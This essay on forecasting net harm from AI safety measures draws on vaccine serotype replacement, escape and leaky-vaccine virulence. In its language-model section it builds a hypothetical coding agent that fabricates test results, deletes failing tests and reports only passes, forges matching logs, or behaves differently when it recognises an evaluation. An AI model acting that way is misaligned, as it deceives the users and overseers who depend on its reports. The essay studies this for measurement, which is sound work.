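# Forecasting Net Harm When AI Safety Measures Change Which Misbehaviours Spread

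## The question, with the medical and AI terms it needs

A safety intervention is any change that a developer or a government makes to an AI system's training, filters, access or rules of use to reduce its harmful behaviour. Developers usually test an intervention against the misbehaviour they designed it for, called the targeted behaviour, but forecasters need to estimate the change in total harm. An intervention that cuts the most visible misbehaviour by 90% also cuts total harm by 90% if that misbehaviour caused all the harm and nothing grows in its place. If it caused half the harm, total harm falls by 45% if all other misbehaviours stay the same, by less if some of them increase, and by more if the intervention reduces them too.

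Public health researchers have measured the same problem with vaccines against pneumococcus, a common bacterium. These vaccines cover only some varieties of it. Surveillance systems in several countries have counted disease from both covered and uncovered varieties since infant vaccination began. Disease from the uncovered varieties rose and offset part of the gain. The analogy to language models may fail at several points, but the medical vocabulary is still useful because it separates things that are easy to confuse when discussing AI.

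### Pneumococcus, serotypes and conjugate vaccines

*Streptococcus pneumoniae*, or pneumococcus, lives in the human nose and throat. Most strains have an outer coat of complex sugars, called a capsule, and each chemically distinct capsule defines a serotype. *Chapter 17* of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's vaccination handbook (Gierke, Wodi and Kobayashi, 2021) reports 100 serotypes as of 2020. Most serotypes can cause serious disease, but a few cause most infections, and those few vary with the patient's age and location.

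Carriage means harbouring the bacterium without being ill. It is very common. Gierke and colleagues give a range of 20% to 60% for school-age children and 5% to 10% for adults without children. Most transmission comes from healthy carriers rather than patients. Most episodes of carriage never lead to illness. Sometimes the bacteria spread to the middle ear, the sinuses or the lungs. More rarely, they cause invasive disease, which means they reach a part of the body that is normally sterile, such as the blood or the fluid around the brain. Meningitis is one form of invasive disease.

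Serotypes differ a good deal in how often carriage turns into disease. The case-to-carrier ratio is the probability that one episode of carriage leads to disease. Flasche, Van Hoek and colleagues (2011), in *Effect of Pneumococcal Conjugate Vaccination on Serotype-Specific Carriage and Invasive Disease*, approximate it by dividing the number of invasive cases from a serotype by the share of people who carry it. A serotype rarely found in throat swabs can therefore cause far more disease than one that is widely carried.

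A conjugate vaccine attaches capsule sugars to a carrier protein, because the sugars alone provoke little protection in children under two. The United States licensed the first pneumococcal conjugate vaccine, PCV7, in 2000 and its successor, PCV13, in 2010; each is named for the number of serotypes it contains. The resulting antibodies bind to particular capsules and mostly don't bind to others, though there are exceptions. PCV7, for example, gives some protection against serotype 6A, which it does not contain. Immunologists call this cross-protection. Conjugate vaccines also reduce carriage of the serotypes they cover, which protects unvaccinated people from exposure but leaves other serotypes with less competition.

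### Replacement and escape

Serotypes appear to compete for the nose and throat. According to Lipsitch's *Bacterial Vaccines and Serotype Replacement* (1999), carrying one serotype lowers the chance that another will colonise the same person, perhaps because both need the same attachment sites or nutrients, or because the strain already present produces substances toxic to the other. A vaccine that clears the serotypes it covers therefore leaves more hosts open to the rest. The resulting rise in serotypes outside the vaccine is called serotype replacement. A serotype that already circulated may become more common, or one that was absent because it could not compete may appear.

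Lipsitch also warned that the serotypes that become more common may tend to cause a different illness, such as ear infections instead of pneumonia, and that in principle another species could replace the old serotypes. A forecaster who tracked only the original illness would miss the replacement.

In vaccine escape, by contrast, the targeted pathogen itself changes. *Reconciling Pasteur and Darwin to control infectious diseases* describes escape as infection by a variant whose epitope, the spot that the immune system recognises, differs from the one the vaccine targets. Day, Kennedy and colleagues (2022), in *Pathogen evolution during vaccination campaigns*, list other ways of coping with immunity: a pathogen may stop making the targeted molecule, release substances that suppress or distract the immune response, or replicate fast enough to overwhelm it at first. Pneumococcus has its own route,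 called capsule switching. The genes for its capsule sit together at one place on the chromosome, and a bacterium can swap that stretch of DNA for another strain's. Yan, Li and colleagues explain in *Pneumococcal conjugate vaccines and antimicrobial resistance* (2026) that a lineage that once had a vaccine-type capsule can then persist under one that the vaccine does not cover.

In replacement, existing strains that the vaccine did not target expand, whereas in escape the targeted strain itself changes. Kennedy and Read (2017), in *Why does drug resistance readily evolve but vaccine resistance does not?*, exclude replacement from their study of resistance because "the intervention is still effective against its intended target". They compare it to *Clostridium difficile*, a gut infection that can follow successful antibiotic treatment for something else. The remedies differ because replacement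 calls for a vaccine that covers more serotypes, while escape means that the existing vaccine has become less effective against its target.

These definitions are hard to apply when a laboratory identifies only capsules, because a strain that has switched capsules then looks like any other non-vaccine serotype. *Mechanisms and impact of genetic recombination in the evolution of Streptococcus pneumoniae* notes that growth in such strains can also produce serotype replacement. Genome sequencing helps distinguish these cases. Assad, La and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the mechanisms of vaccine-induced serotype replacement in Streptococcus pneumoniae*, separate the spread of new lineages from a shift of serotypes within persisting lineages. Even a shift within a lineage is not necessarily escape, since many lineages had both vaccine and non-vaccine capsules before vaccination, and the vaccine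 may simply have removed the strains with vaccine capsules.

### How developers train, test and restrain a language model

A language model is a program that generates text one fragment at a time. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which developers set in stages. In pretraining, the weights are adjusted so that the model gets better at predicting the next fragment across a very large body of text. That text includes careful reports as well as sales patter, excuses and lies, so a pretrained model can produce all of these. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights further using a much smaller set of examples, typically prompts paired with the kind of answer the developer wants.

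In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader may be a person, a second model trained to predict people's ratings, or a program that checks whether code runs. The adjustments depend only on the score. If the grader marks down invented results but overlooks misleading summaries, training discourages the inventions but not the summaries. It may even encourage misleading summaries if they score higher than honest ones.

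Developers look for misbehaviour in several ways. The simplest is to give the model a fixed set of prompts, have a person or another model judge each reply, and calculate the failure rate. Red-teamers act as attackers and search for prompts that produce harmful replies. For agents, which are models that use tools over many steps, testers build simulated workplaces and review the log of what the agent did. After release, monitoring software scans real conversations. Most of these methods start from a written description of the fault, so they are best at counting faults that someone has already thought to describe. Test recognition is a further difficulty, because a model may be able to tell that it is being evaluated and may then behave differently.

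Interventions act at different points in this chain. Some change the weights, for example by removing hazardous documents from the pretraining text, fine-tuning on refusals, or adding a penalty to the grader's score. Filters block certain requests or replies without changing the weights. Access controls determine who may use a model and for what, and company terms or laws can impose similar limits. The point of intervention affects where a substitute could appear. After retraining, one would look for it in the model's own output, but after a filter or a ban, it may appear in what users do. They may rephrase the request, or they may move to another model, method or platform, which is called displacement.

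For example, suppose a user asks a coding agent to repair a program and report on the tests. In open fabrication, the agent writes that all 40 tests passed when it never ran them. In selective omission, it runs the tests, deletes the two that fail, and writes that 38 passed, without mentioning the deletion. Anyone who compares the fabricated report with the log will catch the lie, but every sentence in the selective report is true.

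Now the developer penalises fabrication in training, and the measured rate of fabrication drops by 90%. If omission, which the agent already showed occasionally, becomes more common as a result, that is the counterpart of serotype replacement, and omission is a substitute behaviour. The counterpart of escape would be an altered form of fabrication, in which the agent still invents the results but also writes a false log to match, so the comparison shows no discrepancy. The 90% drop is real under replacement, but under escape it is partly a measurement error.

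### Four explanations for the same complaints

Some months after the penalty, fabrication is rare in the developer's tests, but users complain more often about misleading reports. Four quite different histories could explain those complaints.

The penalty may have caused the omissions by pushing the agent away from fabrication. To establish this, the developer would need to train a copy of the same model without the penalty and test it on the same tasks with the same graders. If that copy omits less, omission is a true substitute for fabrication.

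Alternatively, omission may have been just as frequent before, but nobody recorded it. Vaccine researchers call this unmasking. A laboratory usually grows the bacteria from a swab on a plate and identifies one or a few colonies, so if a person carries two serotypes, it tends to find the more abundant one. If a vaccine removes that serotype, the laboratory finds the other, and vaccinated people seem to have acquired something new. Lipsitch devised a statistical check for whether the increase in a trial is larger than unmasking alone could produce. A grader who notes only the worst fault in each transcript would create the same illusion, because omissions that went unrecorded beside worse fabrications would be recorded once the fabrications were gone. If the developer kept the old transcripts, regrading them for omission would reveal this.

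Or the complaints may be about fabrication itself. The agent may have stopped inventing results on the standard tests but still do so in long jobs, unusual programming languages or other settings the tests leave out. This could be conditional misalignment, in which misbehaviour is absent on standard tests but appears when a prompt resembles the training context. An agent that recognises when it is being tested could produce a similar pattern. In these cases the intervention suppressed less fabrication than the tests suggested, and, unlike with the forged log, the behaviour need not have changed form. More varied tests and a close reading of deployment logs would help check for this.

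Finally, the complaints might have risen without any penalty. More people use newer models, which also take on longer tasks and write longer reports, so there is more to omit. Epidemiologists face the same problem. Feikin, Kagucia and colleagues (2013), in *Serotype-Specific Changes in Invasive Pneumococcal Disease after Pneumococcal Conjugate Vaccine Introduction*, point out that serotypes become more or less common even without vaccines, that heavier antibiotic use can favour resistant ones, and that publicity around a vaccination programme may lead doctors to investigate and report more cases. Dividing complaints by the number of tasks corrects for heavier use, but not for harder tasks or more watchful users.

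These histories can also overlap. One set of complaints might reflect some real substitution, a good deal of unmasking and a background trend, and the developer would have to estimate the share of each.

### Net harm and the counterfactual

Total harm is the sum, over all misbehaviours, of how often each occurs multiplied by how much damage it does on average. With *n* for the number of occurrences, *s* for severity and a subscript for each behaviour:

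H = n₁s₁ + n₂s₂ + n₃s₃ + …

Net harm is total harm, H, with the intervention minus what H would have been without it. If net harm is negative, the intervention has reduced harm.

Severity is used to convert the number of misbehaviours into the amount of harm they do, roughly as the case-to-carrier ratio is used for serotypes. Severity depends partly on detection. A false test report does little harm if a colleague exposes it within the hour, while a deleted test that nobody notices may let a fault into a hospital's software. A substitute can therefore do more harm than the behaviour it replaced even if it is rarer, or less harm even if it is more common. The total must also include harm done outside one company's product, such as harm by users whom a filter sends to a rival model.

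The counterfactual is what would have happened without the intervention, which is seldom the same as what happened before it. To estimate one for pneumococcal vaccination, Feikin and colleagues fitted the pre-vaccination trend in all invasive pneumococcal disease at each site with enough data. They projected that trend forward, holding it level from the fourth year after the vaccine's introduction. They preferred the overall trend because an outbreak of a single serotype can distort the trend in a smaller category. They then split the projected total between vaccine and non-vaccine serotypes in their pre-vaccination proportions, and divided the observed rate in each later year by the projected rate, so a ratio below 1 means less disease than expected. Where a site had fewer than 20 cases a year in an age group, or less than three years of pre-vaccination data, they instead used the average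 of the pre-vaccination years.

AI developers can sometimes do better than the epidemiologists because they can train two copies of a model that differ only in the intervention, which is impossible with countries. Comparing the copies gives a clean estimate of *n* for each behaviour the developer thinks to test. It doesn't show how severe the behaviours are in real use or what users do when a model refuses their requests. To estimate those, a forecaster has to project a trend much as the epidemiologists did, but from a shorter record and across models that also differ in many other ways.

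## What surveillance found after pneumococcal vaccination

### The seven-valent vaccine

At a World Health Organization meeting on serotype replacement in July 2010, experts asked for an estimate of how much had followed PCV7 and how much it varied between places. To produce one, Feikin and colleagues identified 72 surveillance datasets, obtained 32 and kept 21, from North America, Europe, Australasia and Uruguay. They rejected the others for reasons such as low vaccine coverage, too few years of pre-vaccination data, or a large change in how a surveillance system found cases. Nineteen of the 21 had usable figures on invasive disease in children under five, and 15 had them for adults.

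In the first year after introduction, under-fives had 66% less disease from vaccine serotypes than expected, and 45% less invasive disease in total. Disease from other serotypes responded later. The increase was clear by the second year, and by the fifth the rate had reached 2.8 times the expected level. Total disease nevertheless stayed between 51% and 67% below expectation from the second year to the seventh. In the seventh year, the ratios of observed to expected disease were:

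| Age | Vaccine serotypes | Other serotypes | All serotypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 | 0.03 | 2.81 | 0.49 |
| 18–49 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| 50–64 | 0.15 | 1.72 | 0.84 |
| 65 and over | 0.12 | 1.45 | 0.74 |

These programmes vaccinated infants, so adults benefited only because children passed on fewer of the covered serotypes, and vaccine-type disease fell more slowly in adults. After five years, vaccine-type disease among people aged 50 to 64 was 75% below its expected level, but total disease was 6% above its expected level, with a confidence interval from 17% below to 36% above. Total disease did not clearly fall until the seventh year. Feikin and colleagues suggest that chronic illness contributes more to invasive disease in this age group, which would let less aggressive serotypes cause it.

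Only five sites had data for the seventh year, compared with 19 for the first. When the researchers repeated the analysis with those five alone, the results were similar, so the changing mix of sites probably doesn't explain the trend.

### The ten- and 13-valent vaccines

Two broader vaccines followed around 2010. PCV10 added serotypes 1, 5 and 7F to the original seven, and PCV13 added those three plus 3, 6A and 19A. The World Health Organization commissioned a second, larger study of their effects, the Pneumococcal Serotype Replacement and Distribution Estimation (PSERENADE) project. Its main analysis, *Global impact of ten-valent and 13-valent pneumococcal conjugate vaccines* (Bennett, Deloria Knoll and colleagues, 2024), used 527,692 cases from 47 sites in 30 countries between 1991 and 2019. Thirty-two sites used PCV13 and 15 used PCV10. The researchers compared each later year with the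 period before any conjugate vaccine, so their results include the effect of PCV7 wherever a country had used it first.

They grouped the sites by vaccine and by how far PCV7 had already cut disease, then averaged within each group. The ranges given here run from the lowest group average to the highest and are not margins of error. By the sixth year after introduction, disease from the PCV10 serotypes in under-fives had fallen by 96% to 99%. In the same age group, disease from serotypes outside PCV13 had risen 2.3- to 3.3-fold, and total invasive disease had fallen by 58% to 74%. In people aged 65 and over, disease from serotypes outside PCV13 had risen 1.7- to 2.3-fold. Total invasive disease at that age had fallen by 25% to 29% at PCV13 sites and by 4% to 14% at PCV10 sites, where the data were compatible with no change.

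The starting mix of serotypes accounts for much of the difference between the age groups. At a typical PCV13 site, the vaccine's serotypes had caused about 91 of every 100 cases in children under five. Those cases fell by 94% or 95%, leaving about five. The other nine grew by a factor of 2.3 to 3.3, to between 21 and 30, for a total of 26 to 35. In people aged 65 and over, the vaccine's serotypes had caused about 74 of every 100 cases and fell by 71% to 77%, leaving 17 to 21. The other 26 cases grew to between 44 and 60, for a total of 61 to 81. These calculations mix averages from different sets of sites, but the results are close to the measured declines. The uncovered serotypes rose less steeply in older people but offset more of the gain, because they had caused a larger share of the disease before vaccination.

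A small percentage fall in adult cases can still mean many fewer cases. Bennett and colleagues note that because adults far outnumber young children, the vaccines may have prevented at least as many cases in adults as in young children.

The measured benefit also depends on when it is assessed. At the PSERENADE sites, disease from uncovered serotypes rose at a roughly constant rate for eight years. *Serotype Replacement after Introduction of 10-Valent and 13-Valent Pneumococcal Conjugate Vaccines* (Hanquet and colleagues, 2022) followed ten European countries and found that invasive disease fell from 2011 to 2014, then rose from 2015 to 2018 in every age group. By 2018, it was 42% below its level in the PCV7 years among children under five, but only 7% below among people over 65. An assessment made in 2014 would therefore have overestimated the programme's lasting benefit.

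Replacement also differs by illness. *Global impact of 10- and 13-valent pneumococcal conjugate vaccines on pneumococcal meningitis* (Yang, Deloria Knoll and colleagues, 2025) applied the PSERENADE method to meningitis alone, at 42 sites. In children under five, meningitis from serotypes outside PCV13 generally rose to 1.6 to 3.2 times its earlier rate, then levelled off after about six years of vaccination with any of the products. Total meningitis fell by 48% to 74% in these children and by 0% to 36% in adults.

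### Serotype 19A

The best-known replacement serotype is 19A, which PCV7 did not cover. Bennett and colleagues estimate that it roughly doubled under PCV7, while other uncovered serotypes rose about 1.5-fold. Antibiotic use may have helped 19A spread. According to Yan and colleagues, the 19A strains that spread in the United States were often resistant to several drugs, and Feikin and colleagues mention a theory that growing use of macrolide antibiotics favoured them in some countries.

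PCV13 covers 19A, and the rise reversed where countries adopted it. The serotype fell to its pre-vaccine level in about three years. By the sixth year it was 61% to 79% below that level in under-fives, but only 7% to 26% below in people aged 65 and over. At PCV10 sites, 19A kept increasing, reaching 1.6 to 2.3 times its pre-vaccine level in under-fives and 3.6 to 4.9 times in people aged 65 and over. Garcia Quesada, Peterson and colleagues (2024), in *Serotype distribution of remaining invasive pneumococcal disease*, found that 19A caused about 31% of the remaining invasive disease in under-fives at PCV10 sites.

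Bennett and colleagues infer that PCV10 countries would prevent more disease by switching to PCV13. The trend in serotype 19A supports this, but overall disease in young children has so far fallen by similar amounts under the two vaccines. Other differences between the sites may have masked an advantage for PCV13, or other serotypes may have partly replaced 19A.

PCV13 also covers serotype 3 but had little effect on it. The serotype's incidence rose at some sites and fell at others, with no consistent trend under either vaccine, and a trial found that PCV13 did not affect its carriage in vaccinated children. Serotype 3 did not expand at PCV10 sites, although PCV10 does not cover it. Vaccine coverage therefore did not always determine whether a serotype was suppressed or spread.

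### Carriage and disease in England

English children would have gained almost nothing from PCV7 if the serotypes that spread after its introduction had been as dangerous as the ones they replaced. In 2008 and 2009, two to three years after England introduced the vaccine, Flasche and colleagues took nose and throat swabs from 382 people, mostly young children and their families. They compared these with 3,868 swabs taken from a similar group of families in 2001 and 2002. In under-fives, carriage of vaccine serotypes fell from 31.9% to 3.6%, while carriage of other serotypes rose from 15.3% to 45.3%. Total carriage was 48.4% before and 51.0% after, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

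Invasive disease in the same age group still fell, because most of the newly common serotypes had low case-to-carrier ratios. Among people under 60 in 2008 and 2009, serotypes not covered by any of the three vaccines made up 72% of the carried bacteria but only 36% of invasive disease. The three serotypes that PCV10 adds made up less than 5% of carriage but 33% of disease. In older children and adults, carriage of pneumococcus had if anything increased, but invasive disease had not risen overall.

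Some individual serotypes were more extreme. Serotype 11C turned up in eight swabs and caused no recorded invasive disease that year. Serotypes 8 and 12F caused a substantial number of invasive cases but appeared in none of the swabs. With only 382 people tested, the study could easily miss a serotype that one person in 500 carries. Without any carriers to count, the researchers could not calculate case-to-carrier ratios for 8 and 12F, which were among the serotypes most able to distort a forecast.

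Flasche and colleagues warned that increases in serotypes 8, 12F and 22F might offset some of the benefit of PCV13, which England had just adopted. Later surveillance in England and Wales recorded rises in both 8 and 12F (Lo, Gladstone and colleagues, 2019, *Pneumococcal lineages associated with serotype replacement and antibiotic resistance*). Data on invasiveness had correctly identified these two replacements in advance, but not the size of the increases.

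### Differences between countries

Lo and colleagues sequenced the genomes of 3,233 bacteria from children under three with invasive disease in six countries. They also had annual disease rates for Israel, South Africa and the United States, so they could compare the years before any conjugate vaccine with the first years of PCV13. Total invasive disease fell by 58% in Israel, 73% in South Africa and 92% in the United States. Disease from serotypes outside PCV13 doubled in Israel (ratio 2.1, confidence interval 1.6 to 2.9). The researchers detected no replacement in the other two countries.

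Failure to detect replacement is weak evidence that it did not happen, especially in the United States, where the ratio was 1.1 but the interval of 0.5 to 2.4 was consistent with either a halving or a doubling. The PCV13 period covered four years in Israel, two in South Africa and one in the United States, so Israel may have had more time for replacement to show. In South Africa the overall ratio was only 1.2, but there was a clear rise within some genetic lineages that had mostly carried vaccine-type capsules before vaccination. Disease from their non-vaccine members rose from 0.4 to 1.1 cases per 100,000 children.

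The strains that expanded also differed between countries. Serotype 12F became a leading cause of disease in Israel, South Africa and The Gambia, but the lineage responsible in Israel differed from the main one in the two African countries. The Israeli lineage resisted penicillin, and doctors in Israel commonly treat pneumococcal disease with penicillin-family drugs. The African lineage was susceptible to penicillin but resisted cotrimoxazole, which people with HIV in those countries take to prevent infections. Lo and colleagues suggest that local antibiotic use may explain the difference. If they are right, which strain takes over depends partly on pressures unrelated to the vaccine, and a forecast based on the strains that expanded in one country may be wrong for another.

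### How the baseline and the testing affect the result

All these ratios depend on the counterfactual, the disease rate expected without vaccination. Bennett and colleagues estimated it much as Feikin and colleagues had, by continuing each site's pre-vaccination trend for three years and then holding the rate level. They acknowledge that three years may be too long for some sites and too short for others. Most sites had only a few years of earlier data from which to estimate the trend.

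The choice of baseline slope can change the estimate of replacement considerably. Suppose a site recorded 10 cases of non-vaccine disease per 100,000 children just before vaccination and 20 three years later. Against a level baseline, the disease has doubled. If better reporting had already been adding 10% a year, the expected rate is 13.3 and the observed rate is 1.5 times that. The effect was modest in the PCV7 study, where Feikin and colleagues found slightly more replacement when they used level baselines throughout.

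Changes in testing can look like replacement. In 2005, a large referral hospital in Malawi brought in specialist nurses to correct poor technique in taking blood samples. *Blood culture collection technique and pneumococcal surveillance in Malawi* reports that laboratories then found more bacteria in the samples, especially pneumococci, although the hospital was testing about the same share of its patients. If Malawi had introduced a vaccine that year, the better technique would have inflated the apparent rise in serotypes the vaccine didn't cover and hidden part of the fall in those it did.

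In the United States, testing changed in the other direction. Surveillance picked up far fewer cases in outpatients after PCV7, probably because doctors cultured blood less often from patients they did not admit. Surveillance misses infections that nobody cultures, whatever their serotype, so a falling outpatient count can hide a rise in serotypes the vaccine does not cover. For this reason Bennett and colleagues counted only hospital patients at American sites, and Feikin and colleagues counted only hospital patients among under-fives at all sites. Palmu, De Wals and colleagues (2021), in *Similar impact and replacement disease after pneumococcal conjugate vaccine introduction*, also studied children in hospital, and found similar replacement in Europe and North America. Lo and colleagues describe no such restriction, so the 92% fall they report for the United States may be too large.

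Changes in testing habits probably affect meningitis counts less than counts of milder infections, so meningitis offers a partial check. In the PCV7 study, total meningitis in under-fives was 60% lower than expected in the seventh year, close to the reduction for all invasive disease.

Misclassification can also distort surveillance counts, because laboratories used to record serotype 6C as 6A. PCV7 reduces 6A but leaves 6C to spread, so a combined count would obscure both the fall in 6A and any rise in 6C. Flasche and colleagues retested 19 stored samples labelled 6A from the earlier English survey and found that six were 6C. They assumed the same proportion for the samples they had not retested.

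Replacement can even distort estimates of how well a vaccine works against its own targets. One common method compares how often the target serotype appears in vaccinated and unvaccinated patients with pneumococcal disease, using cases caused by non-vaccine serotypes as controls. If vaccination doubles non-vaccine disease in vaccinated children, the ratio of target cases to controls halves in that group, and a component that does nothing appears 50% effective. Bennett and colleagues suspect that this bias helps explain why such studies find PCV13 to be 50% to 65% effective against serotype 3 while national disease rates hardly change.

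### What the data can show about cause

No one randomised whole countries to vaccination, so the evidence that vaccines caused the replacement is indirect. At sites that started vaccinating in different years, vaccine serotypes fell first and others rose after a delay. Randomised trials had already shown that vaccinated children carry more non-vaccine serotypes. The history of serotype 19A is especially persuasive because it rose while vaccines left it out and fell only where a vaccine included it. A general trend in reporting or population health could hardly have produced that pattern.

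Other influences surely contributed. Treatment for HIV lowers a population's susceptibility, an increase in chronic illness raises it, and outbreaks of single serotypes occur from time to time. The findings held when Feikin and colleagues excluded serotypes 1 and 5, which are prone to outbreaks, and they judged the non-vaccine influences to be secondary. That judgment seems fair for the direction of the change and its rough size across many sites, but much less secure for any single country.

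Surveillance is even worse at explaining why places differ. Bennett and colleagues note that the effects of earlier PCV7 use should fade with time, so groups of sites that now use the same vaccine should converge. They often did not, which suggests causes that the analysis did not capture. For the same reason, the researchers do not attribute the larger decline seen in older people at PCV13 sites to that vaccine.

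These studies also do not count pneumonia in which the bacteria never reach the blood, although it causes more pneumococcal illness and death than invasive disease does. Only 8 of the 47 PSERENADE sites were outside high-income countries.

### The 15-, 20- and 21-valent vaccines

Newer vaccines target the serotypes that replaced those covered by earlier vaccines. PCV15 adds 22F and 33F to PCV13, and PCV20 adds those two and five more, including 8 and 12F. PCV21, a vaccine for adults, omits nine of the ten serotypes in PCV10 to make room for others that now cause disease in adults. This relies on infant vaccination to keep the omitted serotypes rare.

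Garcia Quesada and colleagues estimated how much of the remaining disease PCV15, PCV20 and PCV21 could each target. They used cases from 54 sites in 41 countries, mostly from 2015 to 2018, after at least five years of PCV10 or PCV13 use. Depending on age and on the vaccine already in use, the serotypes that PCV15 adds to PCV13 caused 4% to 10% of invasive disease. The range was 14% to 36% for PCV20 and 30% to 54% for PCV21.

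These figures measure coverage, so expecting disease to fall by 36% under PCV20 would mean assuming that the vaccine completely suppresses every added serotype and that no further replacement occurs. There is reason to doubt both assumptions, because serotype 3 persisted under PCV13 and uncovered serotypes rose after each earlier vaccine. Yan and colleagues argue that researchers should judge new vaccines by their effects on carriage, antibiotic use and the spread of resistant lineages, as well as by the serotypes they cover and the antibodies they produce.

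## Pathogens that evolved around vaccines, and vaccines that met little replacement

Pneumococcus responded to vaccination mainly by replacement. Some other pathogens lost or altered the part that the vaccine targets, one grew far deadlier during decades of vaccination, and several have hardly changed. Comparing these cases gives a forecaster some idea of when to expect replacement or escape, and how much harm either tends to do.

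### Vaccines that prevent illness but not transmission

A vaccine can keep its recipient from falling ill without stopping the pathogen from multiplying and spreading. Researchers call such a vaccine leaky. In 2001, Gandon and colleagues published a mathematical model in which leaky vaccines favour more virulent strains, meaning strains that kill more of the unvaccinated hosts they infect. Bull and Antia (2022), in *Which 'imperfect vaccines' encourage the evolution of higher virulence?*, explain the idea with a standard formula from epidemiology. In a population without immunity, the number of new infections that one infected host causes is proportional to

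β / (ν + α)

where β is the rate of transmission, ν is the rate at which hosts recover and α is the rate at which the infection kills them. The model assumes that a strain which multiplies faster transmits more each day but also kills its host sooner, which ends transmission. Natural selection then favours an intermediate growth rate.

Suppose that β rises with the square root of α. The formula is then largest when α equals ν, and half of infected hosts die. Now suppose every host gets a vaccine that cuts the death rate from any strain by 75% and does nothing else. At first, only 20% of infected hosts die. But the formula now peaks at a strain whose α is four times as high, and once that strain has taken over, half of infected hosts die, as before the vaccine. The new strain would kill 80% of infected hosts without the vaccine, and it transmits twice as fast as the old one.

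Gandon and colleagues likewise found that evolution could wipe out the benefit to the population, or even make total deaths rise with vaccination coverage. Vaccines that block infection did not have this effect. The evolution may be slow. Andrew Read, one of the modellers, told BioWorld that virulence took three to four decades to rise in their model of malaria.

Bull and Antia accept that this can happen, but think it does so only in a narrow range of circumstances. If sick hosts stop spreading a pathogen because they stay in bed rather than because they die, a vaccine that only prevents deaths changes little. Biochemical limits may also stop a pathogen from growing faster. Or it may escape the immune response instead of outgrowing it, and an escape mutant need not be more dangerous to unvaccinated people than the original.

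### Marek's disease in chickens

The best evidence for the theory comes from Marek's disease, a herpesvirus infection that chickens catch by inhaling dust from the feathers of infected birds. The disease was fairly mild when a veterinarian first described it in 1907. Today it kills more than 90% of unvaccinated birds. Farmers have vaccinated against it since 1970, but vaccinated birds can still catch and shed the virus.

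Read, Baigent and colleagues (2015), in *Imperfect Vaccination Can Enhance the Transmission of Highly Virulent Pathogens*, tested whether vaccination helps deadlier strains spread. They vaccinated half of 200 one-day-old chicks from unvaccinated hens, and eight days later infected each chick with one of five strains. The mildest strain killed 60% of its unvaccinated hosts over two months, while the two deadliest killed all of theirs within ten days. Only a few vaccinated birds died, all late in the experiment and all infected with the most virulent strains.

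The researchers also measured the virus in dust from the birds' enclosures. On any given day, vaccinated birds shed less virus than unvaccinated birds infected with the same strain. However, unvaccinated birds with the deadliest strains died before shedding much, while vaccinated birds kept shedding for weeks. Over a whole infection, vaccination reduced shedding of the mildest strain but increased shedding of the deadliest by several orders of magnitude.

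In a second experiment, the team housed ten infected chickens with ten healthy, unvaccinated companions to test whether the extra virus infected other birds. Unvaccinated birds infected with either of the two deadliest strains died within ten days, and none of their companions caught the virus. Vaccinated birds infected with the same strains lived for 30 days or more, and all of their companions became infected and died. A third strain took six days longer to kill all of its unvaccinated hosts and spread to every companion even without vaccination, so a small difference in lethality was enough to determine whether a strain could persist.

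Antibodies passed from vaccinated hens to their chicks had a similar effect. In the last experiment, which used modern commercial broilers, the deadliest strain spread from vaccinated birds to other vaccinated birds, so it could keep circulating in a fully vaccinated flock.

Read and colleagues conclude that vaccination can sustain very lethal strains, but they do not claim that it created them. Over the same period, farmed flocks became larger, shorter-lived and less genetically varied, and any of these changes may have favoured virulence. Fiddaman, Dimopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Ancient chicken remains reveal the origins of virulence in Marek's disease virus*, date the first documented increases in virulence to the 1920s, about 50 years before the first vaccine, so vaccines cannot be the whole explanation. Fiddaman and colleagues think leaky vaccines later accelerated the trend,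 together with the growth of the world's chicken population.

Vaccination can also protect unvaccinated birds. *Livestock disease resilience*, a review, describes a later experiment in which unvaccinated birds were less likely to fall ill if the infected birds housed with them were vaccinated. This fits the result for the mildest strain, because a vaccine that reduces daily shedding helps other birds unless the infected bird would otherwise have died very early. Even with today's strains, vaccination has greatly reduced the industry's losses.

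The experiments establish even less about human vaccines. Most widely used human vaccines largely block transmission, and the theory predicts no rise in virulence when they do. Researchers also cannot deliberately infect people with lethal strains to compare them. Bull and Antia find no sign of a major increase in virulence after nearly a century of human vaccination, although they name whooping cough as a possible exception.

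### Whooping cough and the loss of pertactin

Early whooping cough vaccines contained whole killed bacteria. From the 1990s, many countries switched to acellular vaccines, which have fewer side effects and contain only two to five of the bacterium's components. These often include pertactin, a surface protein that helps the bacteria attach to the windpipe. Bacteria that do not make pertactin then spread widely. According to Quanta Magazine's *Vaccines Are Pushing Pathogens to Evolve* (2018), their share of Australian samples rose from 5% in 2008 to 78% in 2012.

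There is strong evidence that the vaccines caused strains without pertactin to spread. *Pertactin-Deficient Bordetella pertussis, Vaccine-Driven Evolution, and Reemergence of Pertussis* (Ma, Caulfield and colleagues, 2021) reports that most strains circulating in the United States had acquired new, independent mutations that disrupt pertactin. So many separate losses would be unlikely without a common pressure. Strains without pertactin were also more common in vaccinated than in unvaccinated patients, and they outcompeted other strains in vaccinated mice. *Rare Detection of Bordetella pertussis Pertactin-Deficient Strains in Argentina* (Carriquiriborde, Regidor and colleagues, 2019) reports that they were rarely detected in that country, where infants received the whole-cell vaccine.

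Whooping cough has also rebounded in several countries with high vaccination coverage, though not to its old level. *Effectiveness of Diphtheria and Tetanus Toxoids and Acellular Pertussis Vaccine in Children* reports that annual cases in the United States remain more than 90% below the roughly 175,000 a year recorded before vaccination. The most recent outbreaks are good evidence against attributing the rebound to the loss of pertactin.

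In France, whooping cough cases in early 2024 were 3.7 times as frequent as before the COVID-19 pandemic, after adjustment for the disease's usual cycles (confidence interval 1.4 to 9.4). *Resurgence of Bordetella pertussis, including one macrolide-resistant isolate, France, 2024* (Rodrigues, Bouchez and colleagues, 2024) reports that 66 of 67 bacterial samples tested from this resurgence made pertactin. Between 2016 and 2020, 51% of French samples had lacked it. *The evolution of pertactin expression in Belgian circulating B. pertussis strains* (Martini, Soetens and colleagues, 2026) reports the same reversal in Belgium, where the share of samples without pertactin peaked at 65% in 2018, but all 94 samples tested from 2022 and 2023 made it.

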